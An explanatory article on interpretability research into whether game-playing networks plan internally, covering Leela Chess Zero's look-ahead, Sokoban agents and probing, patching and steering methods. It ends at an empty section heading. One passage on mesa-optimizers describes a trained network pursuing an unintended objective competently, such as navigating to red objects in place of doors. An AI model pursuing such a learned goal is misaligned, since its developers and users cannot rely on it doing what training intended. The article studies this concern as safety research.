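# Evidence of learned internal planning in game-playing neural networks

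## What counts as planning inside a network, and how it is tested

Computer programs that play board games well have usually combined a neural network with a hand-written search program. The network has learned from a very large number of games and quickly evaluates positions. The search program plays out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate each one. To guide its choice of moves, it uses a policy network, which takes a game state and outputs a probability for each possible move. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The search program is often Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of move sequences from the current position, explores mainly the branches that the network rates highly, and uses results from deeper in the tree to revise the estimates at the top.

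A policy network can also play alone, by making its most probable move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the policy network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with a single forward pass per position. There are two obvious explanations. The network may apply a huge store of learned patterns. A knight fork, for instance, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, has a recognisable shape that a player can spot without calculating. Or the network may calculate, between input and output, that a sacrifice now and the forced reply allow a checkmate on the following move, and this result influences its choice of the sacrifice.

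The same question comes up for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a network so that rewarded actions become more likely. Model-based agents have some explicit means of predicting what their actions will do. AlphaZero gets the rules of the game from its designers. MuZero learns its own predictive model, but its designers planned for that model and attached MCTS to make use of it. A model-free agent has neither a supplied model nor a part built to learn one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give as their example the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If a DRC plans, it learned to. (Leela's network fits neither label well. Its developers trained it to imitate the output of MCTS runs by an earlier network, so it learned from search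 without having any search attached.)

Good play does not show that a network plans internally. DRC agents solve more Sokoban levels if they get extra computation before their first move, which looks a lot like planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) guessed that a straightforward model-free agent could play chess well only by learning something like a tree search internally. They reasoned that training has to find rules of thumb that hold in every position, whereas a search during play only has to deal with the current one. Strong networks that play without an external search now exist, and they might confirm or refute that guess. Testing it requires examining their internal computation and agreeing on what to look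 for.

### Plans, look-ahead and search

A toy maze helps distinguish the terms. A mouse stands at a junction and can go left or right. Either corridor leads to another junction, where the mouse can turn up or down to reach a dead end. One of the four dead ends holds cheese. A network takes an overhead view of the maze as input and outputs one step at a time.

"Left, then up" is a plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, $\{a_t \text{ for all } t > t_0\}$, where $t_0$ is the present. They wanted precise terms because earlier researchers had claimed that the DRC plans without making clear what that meant. The harder part is to say when a plan exists inside a network. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state now, and $s_k$ a state that the game might reach later. The network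 causally represents a plan if some simple model $m$, such as logistic regression, meets two conditions:

- Prediction: given $z_t$ and $s_k$, the model gives the action that the agent goes on to take in that later state, $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, with sufficient accuracy on average.
- Causality: if a researcher changes $z_t$ so that $m$ now gives a different plan, the agent's later actions change to match.

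It matters that $m$ is simple, because it receives the later state as an input. A powerful enough $m$ could compute a good move in $s_k$ without using the network at all.

Search requires more. Taufeeque and colleagues define a search algorithm as one that generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The plans may be partial, and the evaluation may use rules of thumb instead of exactly predicting the resulting position. In the maze, a network that searches would represent "left, up", "right, down" and perhaps the other two routes, score each by whether it ends at the cheese, and choose the highest-scoring one.

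Look-ahead is a weaker standard. A network looks ahead if it uses a representation of future moves to choose the present one, even if it represents only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela uses future moves along one line. They list as a limitation that they did not test whether it compares lines, "what one might call *search*".

Bush and colleagues define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This is close to older usage. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require the agent to consult an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because it would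 rule out planning in model-free agents by definition. Their definition doesn't specify how the agent must predict consequences.

The two sets of definitions differ on an agent that holds one plan at a time. If a network forms a route, detects that a wall blocks it, and repairs the blocked stretch, it has formed, evaluated and followed a plan, so it meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues. It has never chosen between competing plans, though, so Taufeeque and colleagues would say it has a causally represented plan but does not search. This difference matters because the two groups studied nearly the same Sokoban agent and described it differently. One saw a strong resemblance to a known search algorithm, while the other reported, with low confidence, no explicit search.

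### Four claims of rising strength

Much of the confusion about planning networks comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as if it supported a stronger one. There are at least four claims that someone might be making:

1. Researchers can decode future moves from the network's internal activity.
2. Those representations affect the move that the network chooses.
3. The network represents several plans and compares them.
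4. The comparison uses an objective that the network explicitly represents.

For the mouse, the weakest claim is that "up" can be read from the network while the mouse is still at the starting junction. To show that this representation has an effect, researchers would have to change "up" to "down" and see the mouse go somewhere else. To show that the network compares routes, they would also have to find the routes it rejected and what caused it to reject them. An explicit objective would be an internal score, such as one for closeness to the cheese, that redirects the mouse when someone changes it.

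A network could compare plans without having such an objective. For example, it might discard every route that hits a wall and keep whichever one remains, without any general measure of success. The evaluation that Bush and colleagues require is more than an effect on the network's choice but less than a full comparison of plans, since a network can meet the requirement by repairing a single plan.

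The explicit objective links these networks to a concern about AI safety. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm inside the system, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably; the person who designed it did the optimizing. If a training process produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that performed well on the training tasks, and no programmer specifies it. Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors"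 and "reach red things" earn the same reward there, so training could produce either objective, and the difference shows only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In that maze the agent might navigate competently to the wrong thing, which is potentially much more dangerous than getting lost. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that training could produce a powerful optimizer when nobody intended one. They conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

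### Reading and editing a network

Two networks could both guide a mouse through a maze to the cheese every time, but in different ways. One has no memory, so at each junction it processes the picture of the maze afresh and turns towards the cheese. The other is recurrent, which means that it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It computes the route "left, then up" at the start, stores it and follows it. Because the mouse behaves the same way in both cases, watching it can't show which network is guiding it.

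A probe is the usual first tool. Researchers run a network on thousands of mazes and record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while the mouse is at the starting junction. They label each record with the turn the mouse later made at the next junction, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by learned weights $w$ and adds up the results; a high score $w \cdot h$ means "up" and a low one means "down". On new mazes, the probe would do well with the route-storing network. It could do just as well with the memoryless one, because that network has to process the cheese's position to determine which side it is on, and its activations can easily encode the cheese's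 height too.

Activation patching goes further by intervening in the network's computation. Researchers run the network on a "clean" maze, where the mouse reaches the cheese by going left and then up, and on a "corrupted" copy, where the route is left and then down. They then rerun the clean maze, replacing some activations with the corresponding ones from the corrupted run. Patching the stored state of the route-storing network makes the mouse later turn down and miss the cheese. When researchers patch the memoryless network at the starting junction, the mouse still goes left and then up, because the network processes a new picture at the next junction.

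For a network like Leela's, researchers usually measure the effect of a patch on the log odds of the best move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move. A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%. If the corrupted input differs from the clean one in many ways, nearly every part of the network will seem to matter. Jenner and colleagues therefore made small random changes to chess positions and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. Such changes are more likely to matter for reasons that can only be seen by working out moves ahead.

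Ablation removes a part instead of replacing it, typically by setting its activations to zero. Zeroing the stored route would leave the route-storing network with only the current picture. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) uses a similar method on a Sokoban network. It sets the previous value of selected channels to zero and recomputes their activation from the previous observation only, which removes their long-term information but keeps the results of short-term computation. A more selective ablation removes only the direction $w$ that a probe reads, by replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. The probe's score for the result is zero, and everything orthogonal to $w$ is unchanged.

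Steering pushes the activations towards a chosen reading. Bush and colleagues simply add a probe's weights for the wanted class to the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues compute the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a target $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{w}{\|w\|^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot w)$$

and then count how often the agent's action changes accordingly. Setting $\alpha$ takes some care. If it is too low the edit may do nothing, and if it is too high the agent starts to act at random, which is an effect of a kind but says nothing about plans.

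A network without memory recomputes everything at each move, so it needs a different experiment from the one that revealed the stored route. The experiment must test whether editing a future move changes the present one. The toy maze is too easy for this because the first turn depends only on which side the cheese is on. The test needs positions in which the first move is good only because of a later one. Jenner and colleagues therefore used chess puzzles, and kept only those that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not.

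### Why a successful probe is not enough

There is a simple argument that decoding shows nothing if the decoder can be arbitrarily powerful. If the network and the game are both deterministic, the starting position fixes every later move, so a powerful enough probe could in principle predict those moves from the raw board, before the network has computed anything. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) borrows a name for this problem from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina", because being able to decode objects from the retina's signals does not mean that the retina recognises objects. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the common view that a linear probe finds features the network uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the network does not use.

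Simplicity only helps up to a point, however. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as well, 80 to 83%, on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary text with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. In a related comparison, probes of networks that started with random ones scored only 60 to 63%. The ready-made representations did not explain everything, because in artificial tasks the networks encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were irrelevant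 noise.

In games, the likely confound is information about the current position that passes through the network and happens to reveal a later move. Controls can rule out some of these cases. Jenner and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, which shows how well a probe can do without anything the network learned. Bush and colleagues compared theirs with probes that saw only the raw Sokoban board. Researchers can also train the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its score on those from its score on the real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends such baselines but stresses that a good probe score establishes only that the information is present, since later layers may not use it.

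Researchers who look for planning in language models also hold that a probe's ability to predict future outputs doesn't by itself show planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a task that requires no planning even though a probe could probably predict many of the future outputs. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires that an internal feature both encode a future word and influence the steps leading up to it. It has a "can't say" category for cases such as a future word that already appears in the prompt. Similar cases arise in chess. The square where a piece will land two moves from now may already be relevant to the network's current move because an undefended rook is on it.

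### What interventions leave open

Interventions are much better evidence of use, but they can miss real use or suggest use that isn't there. If a researcher ablates a component and play does not suffer, the network may still have been using it, because another component can hold a copy of the same information. If play gets much worse, the component may be essential to planning, or the edit may just have put the network in a state it doesn't normally enter. Comparing the edit with random edits of similar size helps to tell these apart, as does checking that behaviour changed in the predicted direction. For example, if an edit is meant to send a mouse down, seeing the mouse turn down is far better evidence than seeing it walk into a wall.

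Researchers also test separately whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient. They test necessity by ablating the component and checking whether behaviour degrades. For sufficiency, they keep it intact and replace the activations everywhere else. Barez and colleagues report that the sets of components researchers identify rarely pass both tests while staying small, and typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. They add that successful steering shows causal influence but not the mechanism, since an edit can affect several features at once or work through a route the network does not ordinarily use.

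All these tools are best suited to testing the two weaker claims, that future moves are decodable and that they affect the choice. Evidence that a network compares plans is bound to be patchier. Bush and colleagues test each of their three conditions in a separate step. They probe for the parts of a plan, watch how the decoded plan develops, and steer the agent by editing it. They look for evaluation of plans in the second step, which they describe as qualitative and which consists largely of finding cases where a better route replaces a bad one. Such cases suggest evaluation, but a plan might improve step by step without the network having predicted where the old one led. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for something more definite, a stored value for each plan, and their probe did not find one. The network might still store such values in a form the probe cannot read.

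## Leela Chess Zero: signs that the network represents its own future moves

Jenner and colleagues tested the two weaker claims on Leela: that its activations represent future moves, and that these affect the move it plays. Earlier researchers had mostly found learned algorithms in small networks trained for the purpose, whereas Leela's developers built it to win at chess, not to be easy to study. Chess is also a useful test case because people already know how to write programs that calculate moves ahead, which gives researchers some idea of what to look for inside a network.

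In the puzzle used as the running example, White's only winning move is knight to g6, where a pawn can take the knight. Black has to take, because the knight gives check and White's queen covers g8, the square the king would run to. The capture opens the h-file, and White's rook goes from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Without the rook move, White has lost a knight for nothing. Each player's action counts as one move, so the rook's is the third move of the principal variation. Its source square, where the piece starts, is d4, and its target square, where the piece lands, is h4. The knight and the capturing pawn both have g6 as their target square.

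### The network and its training

The version of Leela in the study, T82, was the strongest that the project officially supported when the work began. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model has a vector (a list of numbers) for every token of text, whereas Leela has one for each of the board's 64 squares. Each vector has 768 numbers and initially encodes what stands on its square. The network's 15 layers then update it in turn. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Within each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. The network has about 109 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest version of GPT-2.

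The way Leela outputs moves made it much easier to study. The network scores each move using only two of its 64 final vectors, the ones on the move's source and target squares, and then converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. Information about h4 can therefore influence the knight move only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on their source and target squares, so information about the rook move would be on d4 or h4. All three of their experiments build on this guess, which told them where on the board to look.

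Leela's designers built in some knowledge of chess. The input for each square encodes which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move, so the network didn't have to learn the geometry of moves. Leela also normally receives a history of eight board positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play the same way without that history, because otherwise they would have had to invent a plausible one for every altered position they wanted to test. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original. Some attention heads they had already interpreted also seemed to do the same jobs as before, though they describe this check as anecdotal.

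Leela learned by imitating an earlier network's searches, which affects how to interpret the results. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe the training in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. MCTS chooses every move in the self-play games used for training. For each position, the policy network learns to predict the share of the search's tries that went to each available move. If knight to g6 received 900 of 1,000 tries, the network should give that move a probability of 90%. A second output, the value head, learns to predict the result of the game.

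The Sokoban agent learns from the rewards its own actions bring, whereas Leela's policy network learns from a program that has looked many moves ahead. That makes it less surprising if Leela looks ahead too, since its training rewards compressing the results of search into a single forward pass. But the training target contains only the shares for the immediate moves, not the lines that the search examined, so the target for this puzzle would not show that rook to h4 was the point of knight to g6. If the network represents the rook move, it learned to do so because that helped it predict those shares.

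*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same supervised training for BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. BT4 has 191 million parameters and uses the architecture from *Chessformer* (2026).

### Choosing positions where look-ahead should matter

Jenner and colleagues expected Leela to handle many positions without looking ahead, as strong human players do by intuition. They began with 900,000 tactics puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the principal variation is at least three moves long. The first results on such puzzles were noisy and often small, apparently because the network could solve many of them by pattern matching.

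They fixed this with a much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than T82. A puzzle stayed in the dataset only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

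In the example, this means that the weak network misses both the knight move and the rook move, Leela finds each one when shown the position where it is played, and Black's capture is obvious. Leela has to find the right moves because the experiments look for one particular line. If it gets a puzzle wrong, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and researchers wouldn't know which to look for. The reply has to be obvious because a player's next move usually depends on the opponent's reply, so the third move is predictable only if the second is.

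About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, met the criteria. Jenner and colleagues chose the cut-offs by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, and did not adjust the cut-offs based on any interpretability result. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles.

This selection doesn't make the findings circular, because none of the conditions refers to Leela's internal activations. A network that solved these puzzles without representing the rook move would have passed the filter just as well. But the selection does limit what the results can say about how common look-ahead is. In the comments under an online summary by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seem much less prevalent in random positions, and that a lot of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. The selection also leaves out positions where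 the opponent has a real choice, and positions where Leela goes wrong. (Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated the experiments on puzzles that Leela fails, and found similar patterns.)

The selection also unintentionally favors puzzles in which the first two moves have the same target square, as they do on g6 in the example. These make up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. Usually the square is the same because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, so the dataset consists largely of sacrifices, which are probably hard for the weak network.

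### Patching the square where the rook will land

The first experiment uses activation patching, which needs a corrupted copy of each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. It kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the original best move below 10% while hardly changing Little Demon 2's probability for that move. It also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player, since these often create an even stronger move, such as capturing a queen. It then chose the remaining candidate that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

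In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so any piece on it blocks the rook's check. A player who is not considering the rook move has little reason to care about h6.

Jenner and colleagues then patched one square in one layer at a time and measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the correct move.

Since log odds are the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, lowering them by 1.88 multiplies the odds by $e^{-1.88}$, which is about 0.153. For a move that started at 50%, with odds of 1, this gives

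$$p' = \frac{0.153}{1 + 0.153} \approx 0.13,$$

so its probability falls to 13%. A move that started at 90% has odds of 9, which fall to about 1.37, so its probability falls only to 58%. Researchers like the measure because it registers changes evenly whether the network was hesitant or nearly certain, but a large drop in log odds doesn't always mean that the network would change its move.

In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, patching h4 in the middle layers, and patching g6 in the late layers. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same progression, from the altered square to the third move's target square to the first move's. The altered square has to matter at the start because the two inputs differ only there, and g6 has to matter at the end because the score of the knight move is computed partly from it. But nothing in the architecture requires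 h4 to matter in between.

Patching the third move's target square, h4 or its counterpart in other puzzles, also has a large effect. In layer 10, it lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded that square, the first move's target and the altered square, then took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These maxima average 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the most influential remaining square in each puzzle, yet the third move's target square has more than three times the effect.

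Repeating the interventions with the value head, using the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the best move, gave much the same result. The value head takes its input from all 64 squares in the same way, so the importance of h4 is unlikely to be just a by-product of the policy output's reliance on two squares per move.

The averages hide a lot of variation. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the effects are pretty big where they occur but not very consistent, and that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. The team looked at some of those puzzles by hand and in many cases thought the lack of effect was reasonable, but Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers. Even if h4 matters, this may not be look-ahead, because a memorised pattern for the sacrifice on g6 could include the condition that a rook can safely reach h4.

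### Attention heads that connect the two moves

If information about the rook move is stored on h4 in the middle layers, it has to reach g6 in time to affect the knight move. Only attention heads can move information between squares before the output, so Jenner and colleagues examined them next.

For every pair of squares, an attention head computes a weight that sets how much information it copies from one to the other. With 64 squares, each head has 4,096 of these weights. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time and found that one of the network's 360 heads, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), had a much larger average effect than any other. It often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example), which they describe as moving information "backward in time". In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight for this pair of squares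 is the largest of the head's 4,096.

To test this, the researchers set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The third move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's becomes more important after layer 12, which also fits this explanation.

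It is remarkable that one number out of 1.5 million can do this, but in most of the puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the whole explanation. Other heads may carry the same information, in which case blocking it in one head would often have little effect. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) identifies more heads of this kind in the same fine-tuned network. It also examines how far ahead the network looks and whether it follows more than one branch.

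Another group of heads may help the network work out the rook's next move from h4. Jenner and colleagues call them piece movement heads, because each mostly connects squares that one type of piece could legally move between. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found weaker signs of heads for other pieces and left them out. Their dataset has few puzzles that begin with a king move, pawns seem to need separate heads for moving and capturing, and they suspect that the network handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

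Their hypothesis was that the network uses rook heads to determine what a rook on h4 would attack, even though no rook is there yet. To test it on the example, one would cut every connection leading out of h4 in the rook heads, apart from the one to d4. Sparing that connection lets the network represent the rook move itself while hiding its consequences, which here are checkmate. The actual test used only puzzles with principal variations longer than three moves, so that there was something left to work out after the third. (The example ends on its third move, so it illustrates the method but was not among the puzzles tested.)

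In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5. Jenner and colleagues also tried cutting the connections in the heads for other types of piece, or those leading out of a random square. These equally large edits had little effect, which rules out general damage to the network as an explanation for the drop.

This edit has a far more widespread effect than editing the single weight in L12H12, but it is much less precise. For a rook move, it removes about 1,800 weights in 29 heads. Rook heads presumably also have simpler functions, such as tracking which lines are open in the current position, and Jenner and colleagues accept that piece movement heads probably have many functions unrelated to look-ahead. Some of the damage may come from losing those other functions.

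More recent work on BT4 also suggests that attention carries this kind of information. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, approximated the network's layers with large sets of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then changed individual features. In one position, White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects the queen. Lin and colleagues found three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. When they cut that link in all three, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. When they suppressed the same features more strongly, it fell to 0.7%. They concluded that the network spreads similar functions over several layers, so removing any one of them has a weak effect. If T82 does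 the same, this would help explain why zeroing one weight in L12H12 so often changes little. However, the bishop's control of h7 is a fact about the current position, so this case does not show that the network represents future moves.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that h4 matters, but not that the network encodes which move will be played there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the attention head L12H12. An attention head computes its weight for two squares by multiplying their vectors together through learned matrices. Since L12H12 often gives a large weight to the pair g6 and h4, they reasoned that a probe of the same form should be able to identify h4 when given g6.

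Let $h_y$ be the vector on square $y$ after a given layer, $t_1$ the first move's target square and $t_3$ the third's. The probe gives every square a probability of being $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ are what the probe learns. Each reduces a vector of 768 numbers to 32, so the score for a square is just the dot product of two short vectors, one from the candidate square and one from $t_1$. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. (The learned constant $c$ is, as written, the same for every square, so it cancels out.) The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then finds the source square $s_3$ from the target square:

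$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U'^{\top} V'\, h_{t_3} + c'\right)$$

In the example, the probe would start from g6, which comes from Leela's own output, use it to identify h4, and then use h4 to identify d4. Together, h4 and d4 specify the rook move.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer, and after layer 12 the probe identifies the third move's target square 92% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues got 90% on their version of the dataset. Probes of the same form on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reached only 15%. Guessing one of the 64 squares at random would be right less than 2% of the time, so even an untrained network passes on some useful information about the board. But most of the 92% must come from what Leela learned.

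The probe's high score depends partly on the filter, which kept only puzzles with an obvious reply and a third move that Leela itself plays when it reaches that position. Without those conditions, no probe could score so high. Ordinary positions may not have a single third move to predict.

Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret. The team also tried subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations. This often made play worse, but random changes to the activations had similarly big effects. They also have no experiment in which adding a vector from the probe makes Leela switch to a different line. Taufeeque and colleagues require such a result before they say that a network causally represents a plan. For Leela, the evidence that the third move can be read from the activations and the evidence that it matters come from separate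 experiments. Both point to the same squares, so they probably concern the same information, but nobody has replaced the rook's move with another move in Leela's activations and seen Leela drop the knight sacrifice as a result.

### Black's reply and the shared square

The squares of the second move seem to have little influence. This is unexpected if Leela calculates the line in the example, where the rook has no mate until Black's capture takes the pawn off the h-file. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why but offer two guesses. The replies in this dataset are usually obvious, so the network may need little computation to find them. Alternatively, interfering with the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse, because a player who overlooks the best defence will be just as happy to play the attacking move.

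They are also unsure why information about the first and third moves seems to sit mainly on target squares rather than source squares. The final scores depend on both kinds of square, so the architecture gives no reason to expect the difference.

The second move is hard to study in this dataset because it has the same target square as the first in 83% of the puzzles. In the example, patching g6 affects whatever the network stores there about either move. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked separately at the remaining 17%, about 3,800 puzzles. The second move's target square was not especially important there either, so the overlap does not explain why patching shows little sign of the second move.

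Nearly all of the effects are much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. The overall pattern still holds for patching, the piece movement heads and the probe, but not for L12H12. In these puzzles, zeroing the L12H12 weight that links the third move's target square to the first move's has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues checked whether the head was instead copying information to the second move's target square, but cutting that link had an even smaller effect. They suggest that L12H12 may be doing some other, less important job in these positions.

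The L12H12 result is therefore best read as a finding about accepted sacrifices. Sacrifices may require more look-ahead than other tactics, or the components may have stood out because the dataset contains so many sacrifices. A dataset with more quiet moves, or more exchanges on different squares, might have led the team to other heads.

### What the experiments leave out

Jenner and colleagues call their findings an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the later conference version. Both versions list the same four limitations. The team can't say precisely how Leela implements look-ahead. They followed only a single line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They studied unusually complex positions, so they don't know how look-ahead combines with rules of thumb in the rest of a game. Chess may also favour look-ahead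 more than most tasks do.

In the conversation with Filan, Jenner guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, even in ordinary positions, because it is probably hard for a network to switch circuits off completely. In easy positions, rules of thumb may be enough to choose the move, so removing the look-ahead would change nothing. That would explain the puzzles where the intervention had no effect, but so would an absence of look-ahead in those puzzles, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

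Lin and colleagues have since made some progress on the mechanism. They measured where on the board the features that influence a move are located, using 1,000 random positions and BT4's preferred move in each. In deeper layers, more of the influence comes from the move's own source and target squares, and in the last layer nearly all of it does. This supports Jenner and colleagues' starting assumption, at least for the immediate move, although some of this concentration is unavoidable because of how the network computes its output. Lin and colleagues also report one position, in a newer network, where their method recovers the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described and a more complete chain of computation behind it. They have not yet shown how often the same chain occurs.

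## How deep Leela looks, whether it compares lines, and the pattern-recognition objection

The experiments on the knight sacrifice on g6 went no further than the third move, which is checkmate. Human players often have to calculate deeper, and they compare lines before choosing. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz looked for signs of both in the same fine-tuned Leela network, using the same basic tools of patching, probing and ablation.

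### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. That count includes the move Leela is about to play, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Chess players call such a line a mate in four if it ends in checkmate.

Leela's behaviour varied greatly between types of puzzle, so Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The first target square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The sacrifice on g6 belongs to set 112, because only the rook lands on a different square. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares. Cruz analysed only sets with at least 50 puzzles.

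In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect in set 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and hardly any in 11233. The effect seems to depend on how the player's later move relates to the two moves just before it. It is largest if the opponent has just captured the piece that the player moved, and the player now moves elsewhere. It is smallest if the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved, perhaps because recaptures are often obvious. The same ordering holds for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. Cruz therefore suspects that the network uses similar mechanisms for near and distant moves rather than a separate rule for each depth.

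The attention head L12H12 fits this account fairly well. In set 11223 it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves, and in a few seven-move sets it carries a little from the seventh move's square to the first. Patching the whole head lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 in set 112, enough to take a move from 50% to about a third. No other head has as large an effect in any three-move set. But in sets 122 and 123 no head has much effect, and in set 12344 L12H12 seems to do something else entirely. L12H12 also has a larger effect when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, has a larger effect in five-move puzzles that don't end in mate. Leela seems more likely to use several overlapping procedures, each mostly for a particular kind of position, than one general procedure.

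The evidence that Leela looks ahead to the seventh move is weak. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. In the set shown in most detail, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what Leela can look ahead to. But the weak results may partly reflect the choice of puzzles, which were too few to filter as strictly as before. Cruz required Leela to favour each of the first three moves, but not the fifth or the seventh. If Leela would have played something else by then, a probe for the official seventh move would fail. The influence of the fifth move is well supported in some kinds of position, but these results don't establish whether Leela looks ahead to the seventh move or further.

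It remains unclear how the network represents the opponent's moves. Patching shows no significant direct role for a distinct second or fourth move in any set, although probes can read both with high accuracy. The fourth move is also harder to predict with probes than the fifth. That is odd if the network works through a line in order, because the player's fifth move normally depends on the opponent's fourth. Perhaps the network first represents where the attack will end and only later, or only vaguely, the opponent's moves leading there.

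### Two lines at once

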